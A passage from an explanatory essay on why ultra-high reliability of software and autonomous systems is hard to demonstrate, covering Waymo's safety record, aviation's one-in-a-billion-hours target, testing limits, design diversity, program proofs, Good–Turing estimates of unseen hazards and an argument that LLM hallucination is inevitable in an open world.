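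These are Waymo's own analyses, but they have some outside support. NPR notes that independent analyses by the technology site Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI supported the claim that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) examined federal data and found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling, although accidents in Los Angeles had tripled in a year as the company added cars. That analysis compares Waymo's crash rate with its own earlier rate, not with the rate for human drivers.

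If Waymo's cars had kept driving two million miles a week after July 2025, they would have reached a total of about 240 million by mid-November 2026. The true total may be higher because the fleet grew. This is enough to compare common kinds of crash, but estimating the rate of very rare ones takes far more driving.

The crash rates don't measure most of the failures behind the recalls. Waymo's 12 school-bus citations came within 50 days, when the fleet drove roughly 14 million miles, based on NHTSA's mileage figure. That is about one citation every 1.2 million miles, but none of them affects the crash rates because no collision occurred. The crash rates also exclude the construction-zone entries and the blocked streets in San Francisco. A fair comparison would need the rate at which human drivers do the same things. Waymo's safety board considered such figures for school buses before deciding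 on the recall, and the five other vehicles that passed the bus in Austin suggest that the human rate is well above zero.

Crash rates include some harm from situations that the software mishandled, such as the collision after the officer's signal. Federal investigators are also investigating a Waymo car that struck a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026. If mishandled situations had been causing many injuries, Waymo's advantage over human drivers should have been much smaller. The published rates are therefore good evidence that the cars have been safer on average in the places and conditions where they drove, even with gaps in their software.

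They are weaker evidence about rare events that affect the whole fleet. Waymo's cars share much of their software, so they can repeat the same mistake, as seven did on 18 May, whereas human drivers make different mistakes from one another. An average over ordinary days also includes very few days like that of the San Francisco power cut, and no earthquake of the kind Koopman had in mind.

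## Showing that an aircraft system fails less than once in a billion hours

In civil aviation, a failure condition is catastrophic if it would probably destroy the aircraft and kill people on board. Each such condition should occur less than once in a billion flight hours (10⁻⁹ per hour). This target is too strict for anyone to check in advance by counting failures, whereas cars crash often enough for analysts to compare Waymo's crash rates with those of human drivers.

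American and European regulators explain the one-in-a-billion figure in their guidance. Past records showed about one serious accident per million flight hours, and faults in aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. For a new aircraft to do no worse, its systems together should cause at most one serious accident per ten million hours. The regulators assumed a round figure of about 100 potential catastrophic failure conditions per aircraft and divided the allowance equally among them, which gives 10⁻⁹ per hour for each. They did not count the conditions, and engineers can analyse only those they have identified.

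Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, consider the target reasonable. If a system just meets it, there is about a 10 per cent chance of at least one catastrophic failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many such systems. But they point out that the American rule excluded software faults from the figure. The aviation software standard of the time gave guidelines on good practice but set no numerical failure rate, because its writers had found no method of estimating one that they trusted. *Design for Validation* quotes a senior official of the British Civil Aviation Authority, which had certified the Airbus A320, as conceding that the authority could not fully verify the flight software on which the airliner depends.

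### Three billion hours without a failure

Suppose a system fails at a constant rate of p per hour, and engineers want to show by testing alone that p is below 10⁻⁹. The best result they can hope for is a test with no failures. The probability that the system runs for T hours without failing is

e^(−pT)

For 95 per cent confidence, the test must be long enough that a system failing at exactly the target rate would have only a 5 per cent chance of passing:

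e^(−pT) = 0.05, so T = ln(20)/p ≈ 3/p

For p = 10⁻⁹ this is 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years for one unit. Testing 1,000 units at once would still take about 340 years. A single failure during the test raises the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours.

In 1993, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They consider a system that is allowed to fail once in a billion ten-hour flights. The expected wait for its first failure is over a million years when testing one copy and 114 years when testing 10,000. They add that such systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies.

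Running tests faster than real time helps only if the program handles inputs rarely. If each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected wait falls to 1.3 years for a program that handles one input a day. A flight-control program handles about ten or more inputs a second, so testing it this way saves no time.

Fixing bugs during the test doesn't shorten it enough either. Butler and Finelli used data on a program whose probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 more years (the match with the earlier figure is a coincidence). For five other programs, the wait for the last bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. The bugs that cause failures most often tend to appear first, so each later bug takes longer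 to find and fixing it improves the program less.

The same calculation gives a much smaller requirement for cars. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, applied it to the American rate of 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles that the cars must drive without a death. At an average of 25 mph this takes 11 million hours, less than half a per cent of the aircraft requirement, and a large fleet can drive that far in a few years. Measuring the death rate to within 20 per cent would take about 8.8 billion miles, because it requires nearly 100 deaths. Both figures assume that the cars, their software and the roads stay the same throughout, but Waymo changed its software repeatedly in 2025 and 2026.

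### Confidence from before the test

Besides the final test, engineers rely on the results of reviews, the developers' methods and experience with earlier designs. In Bayesian terms, this evidence gives them a prior probability that the system is good enough, so a shorter test might convince them.

Littlewood and Strigini calculated how much the test would contribute. For engineers who start with no relevant knowledge, the probability that a system runs for another t hours after t₀ hours without failure is

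t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without failure, a system has an even chance of running another 1,000 without failure, but only about one chance in a thousand of running another million. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, engineers can conclude after the same test that the chance of a million hours is even only if they had put it at 46 per cent beforehand, so the test adds just four percentage points. A different starting belief could give the test more influence, but the engineers would still have to justify that belief.

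A good record with earlier products is only limited evidence that the next one will meet the target of fewer than 10⁻⁹ failures per hour. If a development method has met the target n times out of n, and engineers began with no opinion about how often it would succeed, the probability of success next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes this is 11/12, which leaves a one in twelve chance that the next product misses the target. Confirming that the ten earlier products met it would itself take billions of hours of operation.

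Experience in service is better evidence because the system operates in real conditions. But even 10,000 aircraft, each flying 3,300 hours a year, would take about 91 years to fly 3 billion hours. If engineers change the software during that time, they have to argue that the hours flown with the earlier version still count.

They can make that argument if the changes are small and the parts interact in simple ways. Civil engineers and aircraft designers have long built trust by making small changes to proven designs. But a small change to a program's text can greatly change its behaviour, and Littlewood and Strigini note that nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two programs are. They ask, for example, whether building an automatic landing system is similar to building a fly-by-wire system, which passes the pilot's commands through a computer.

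Prior evidence can therefore shorten the test considerably for a familiar design. It supports a much weaker claim about anything new, where designers are most likely to have left something out.

### Three programs and a vote

Another reply is that a system can be more reliable than any of its parts. Aircraft carry spare hardware for this reason, but identical copies of a program contain identical bugs. Under design diversity, separate teams write different programs to the same specification, and the system uses the output that most of the programs agree on.

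Butler and Finelli consider three programs that run once a second and each fail on one execution in a million. If they fail independently, the probability that at least two fail together is about 3 × (10⁻⁶)², so the system's failure rate is

3 × (10⁻⁶)² × 3,600 ≈ 10⁻⁸ per hour

This is close to the aviation target, and testers could show in about 35 days that each program is good enough. If the programs' failures are not independent, testers can infer from the individual failure rates only that the system's rate is between zero and about one failure in 100 hours.

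John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 versions of a program written separately and ran each on a million test cases. Versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One reason is that some inputs are hard for every programmer. Suppose that 1 per cent of inputs are hard, and that each program fails on one hard input in 10,000 and never on an easy one. Each program then fails once in a million executions, but two of them fail together 100 times as often as they would if their failures were independent.

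A test of reasonable length also cannot show that programs are independent enough. Butler and Finelli imagine programs that would fail together about once in ten billion hours if they were independent, but actually fail together once in ten million. Testers who ran them for 100 years would have about a 92 per cent chance of seeing no joint failure.

In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini find clear evidence that diversity brings some gain in reliability over a single program. But engineers can't assume how large the gain will be, and it doesn't extend to anything missing from the specification. All the teams work from the same specification, so if it omits something, the three programs could all produce the same wrong output.

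Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, later proposed collecting evidence for a program's "probability of perfection", the chance that it will never fail because of a design fault. This approach avoids having to show that failures are independent. An engineer could pair a complex program that fails on one demand in 10,000 with a very simple backup that has one chance in 1,000 of being imperfect. Under suitable assumptions, the pair fails on at most one demand in ten million. A mathematical proof would be the strongest evidence that the backup is perfect.

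### What a proof leaves out

A program proof shows that a program will meet a formal specification on any computer that runs it correctly. The proof can cover every permitted input, including inputs too rare to occur in any test.

The philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith argued in *The Limits of Correctness* (1985) that such proofs establish "relative consistency" rather than correctness. He distinguished a program, the model of the world on which its designers base it, and the world itself. Designers write both the program and its specification in terms of the model, so a proof can show that the two agree, but not that the model fits the world.

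Even within a model, a specification may not express what its author wanted. Smith gives the example of a program that must find two numbers whose product is a given number C. Given 14, it returns 1 and 14. The author, who expected 2 and 7, adds the condition that neither answer may be 1. The program now returns −1 and −14. Someone could have proved that the program satisfied its specification both times.

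Anyone who knows what factors are can spot these mistakes, but it is harder to notice that an entire part of the world is missing. For example, a buyer might specify a refrigerator's temperature, power and size without adding that it must not fling objects across the room when the door opens. McCarthy's rowboat example raised the same difficulty.

Smith's main example is a false alarm at Thule in Greenland, where the United States had just installed a radar to detect Soviet missiles. On 5 October 1960, the radar detected the rising moon and reported what looked like a large attack. According to Time's *Reaching for the Moon*, the radar's pulses travelled 240,000 miles to the moon and returned after 2.6 seconds, and on the screens the echoes looked just like those from much nearer missiles.

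Accounts of the reaction differ. The National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (2012) states that people quickly realized the report was false, while the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Moon and Nuclear War* notes that some accounts describe a sense of panic. In Smith's version, the officers who assessed the threat considered facts the radar system did not have: international tension was not especially high, the system was new, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York.

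*BMEWS* (McManus, 1996), a memoir by a technician who worked at the site, describes the repair. Engineers made the receivers change frequency every second and a half whenever the moon was due to rise in the radar's view. By the time an echo returned from the moon, the receiver was tuned to a different frequency. McManus's account of the alarm seems to be second-hand, because it mentions people closing the doors of the Cheyenne Mountain command centre, which did not exist yet.

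In Dietterich's terms, the moon was in the known universe but outside the modeled one, as were Uber's jaywalkers. A proof would not have revealed the omission if the specification did not include the moon. A simulation based on the same model would not have revealed it either because, as Smith argues, a simulation also tests the program against the model rather than the world.

Proof is still useful. Smith acknowledges that attempting a proof forces designers to state their model explicitly, which often exposes mistakes. For example, someone who lists everything that can reflect a radar pulse might think of the moon. In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini thought proofs might eventually give almost complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, though they knew of no such problem at the time.

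In larger systems, the decisive errors are often in the requirements. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson, in a column quoted by the blogger egdaylight, attributes "virtually all accidents involving software" to unsafe requirements. On this view, proving that the code meets its requirements would prevent few accidents. Smith preferred to trust systems that had proved reliable over a long period of real use. For an aircraft, that approach again faces the problem of the 3 billion hours.

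### Estimating how much nobody has seen

Engineers can estimate how often new kinds of surprises will appear, even though they can't describe them in advance. Alan Turing developed a method for this while breaking codes during the Second World War, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953.

Suppose a company keeps a log of every surprise its systems meet and sorts the entries by type. The log contains 10,000 entries, and 30 types appear in it exactly once. The missing mass is the total probability of all the types that have not appeared. The Good–Turing estimate of it is

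(types seen exactly once) / (entries in the log) = 30 / 10,000 = 0.003

The chance that the next surprise is of a new type is therefore about 0.003, or 3 in 1,000.

This works because an entry removed from the log at random can stand in for the next surprise. Its type is new only if it appears nowhere among the other 9,999 entries, which is true of 30 of the 10,000 entries. The method needs no list of possible types and no guess about how many there are, so it is well suited to unknown unknowns.

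An estimate can be wrong by chance, however. In 2000 David McAllester and Robert Schapire proved an upper limit for the missing mass M that holds whatever the probabilities of the individual types. With probability at least 1 − δ,

M ≤ G + (2√2 + √3) × √[ln(3/δ)/n]

where G is the Good–Turing estimate and n is the number of entries. For 95 per cent confidence, δ is 0.05, and the limit is

0.003 + 4.56 × √(4.09/10,000) ≈ 0.003 + 0.092 = 0.095

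The log therefore supports a best estimate of 3 new types per 1,000 surprises, but this theorem guarantees only that the true rate is below 95 per 1,000, about 32 times the estimate. Later inequalities reduce the limit to about 50 per 1,000, still 16 times the estimate. The limit is loose partly because it must hold for every possible set of probabilities. To bring the second term of McAllester and Schapire's formula down to 0.003, the company would need a log of about 9.5 million surprises.

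Both calculations assume that all surprises, including the next one, are independent draws from the same fixed set of probabilities. A new airport, a software update or a war can change those probabilities. Surprises also arrive in groups, as Waymo's requests for help did during the San Francisco power cut. The log contains only surprises that somebody noticed, so a silent failure like MYCIN's advice about cholera would not be in it.

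The estimate also depends on how analysts group the entries. If they record each arrangement of cones separately instead of putting every construction zone under one heading, many more types will appear only once, and the estimate will rise although nothing on the road has changed. Cases belong in the same group if a repair for one also works for the others, but Waymo's repeated recalls suggest that this is hard to judge beforehand.

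Finally, the estimate does not measure severity. If the company logs one surprise every 1,000 flight hours, new types appear at a rate of

0.003 / 1,000 = 3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour

This is 3,000 times the target for one catastrophic failure condition. New types of failure alone would meet that target only if fewer than one in 3,000 of them were catastrophic, and we cannot tell from the log whether that is so. Good–Turing therefore gives an estimate of the prior probability of the catch-all hypothesis, "something else", but not of the effects such a failure would have.

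### When the rare cases add up

The estimate also does not show how soon new types will stop appearing. If hazards are heavy-tailed, as Koopman warned about roads, new types will keep appearing long after engineers have fixed the common ones.

The same log is consistent with very different futures. The table ranks types of surprise from most to least common and compares three ways their frequency might decline among the rarer types. All three fit a log of 10,000 entries in which 30 types appear once. The last two columns assume that conditions stay the same.

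| How the rarer kinds thin out | Types expected exactly twice in the log | Chance the next surprise is new, after 10,000 entries | After 1 million | After 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each kind is about 3 per cent rarer than the one before | 15 | 0.003 | 0.00003 | 0.0000003 |
| Doubling the rank makes a kind 4 times rarer | 7 or 8 | 0.003 | 0.0003 | 0.00003 |
| Doubling the rank makes a kind 2.4 times rarer | 3 | 0.003 | 0.0012 | 0.0005 |

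Suppose that engineers repair each kind of surprise perfectly as soon as it appears. With a log 100 times as long, one hundredth of the remaining surprises would be left in the first world and about 40 per cent in the third. A company that assumed it was in the first world when it was in the third would badly overestimate its progress.

The log contains some evidence about whether real hazards have a heavy tail. Many types seen once but very few seen twice would suggest one, as the second column shows. But with numbers this small, chance could easily produce a misleading pattern, and the log gives little direct evidence about types far rarer than any it contains.

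Software faults seem to behave this way at least sometimes. Littlewood and Strigini cite a study of some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Testers are unlikely to find any particular fault of this kind, but errors will still occur in a program with thousands of such faults, or in a fleet running thousands of copies of a program with one.

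Koopman's argument doesn't prove that a safe rate is out of reach, because the rare kinds might be mostly harmless, or one fallback might handle many of them. For example, a car that stops for anything it can't identify doesn't need a separate fix for each new obstacle. But stopping can be unsafe on a fast road, and an aircraft can't stop in the air.

### Is error inevitable in an open world?

Xu (2025) draws a stronger conclusion in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, arguing that no learning system can avoid errors if its future is unbounded. The paper is about hallucination, the tendency of large language models to produce false statements that sound plausible, but Xu intends the argument to apply to any learner, including people.

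Xu uses "closed world" for an environment in which what a system learned from the past stays valid, and distinguishes this from the closed-world assumption in logic. In an open world, time, space and tasks have no limits, and the future may differ from the past. The argument then runs as follows:

1. A system has only a finite number of past examples, and many different rules fit them equally well.
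2. The system has to choose one of these rules to deal with new cases.
3. The examples cannot show which rule will fit the future, so any choice may turn out to be wrong.

Xu illustrates this with Bertrand Russell's turkey, which expects food every morning because it has always received it, until the farmer kills it. Adding a second program to catch the errors doesn't solve the problem, because the second program also has to generalise from past examples. Answering "I don't know" to everything unfamiliar doesn't solve it either, because a system that has learned "1 + 1 = 2" and "x × 2 = x + x" should be able to work out 1 × 2.

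Xu distinguishes these errors from failures to reproduce facts in the training data, which developers can in principle correct. Xu also rejects an earlier proof that hallucination is inevitable, partly because it relied on an infinite set of inputs. Real inputs and outputs have a limited length, so their number is finite.

The argument does show that past data cannot guarantee correct behaviour in every possible future, since for any system someone can describe a future in which it goes wrong. But this doesn't determine how often the system will actually go wrong; the turkey's rule, for example, failed on only one morning.

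Xu acknowledges that errors can become rare or negligible in restricted domains. Suzuki and colleagues (2025), whose work Xu discusses, go further and argue that developers can make the probability of hallucination as small as they like with enough good data and suitable algorithms. Xu accepts that hallucination can be largely reduced if the conditions of use match the training data, but denies that anyone can count on this. The two positions are compatible, because Suzuki and colleagues describe what is possible when the conditions do match.

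A system that is certain to fail eventually can still have a very low failure rate. A machine that fails at a constant rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour will almost surely fail if it runs forever, yet it has an even chance of lasting 79,000 years. Xu's argument does not rule out such a machine, but it does mean that past data alone, however extensive, cannot establish that the rate will stay at 10⁻⁹. Regulators who set that target have already accepted that failures may happen, but they still need grounds for expecting the next few decades of flying to resemble the last few.
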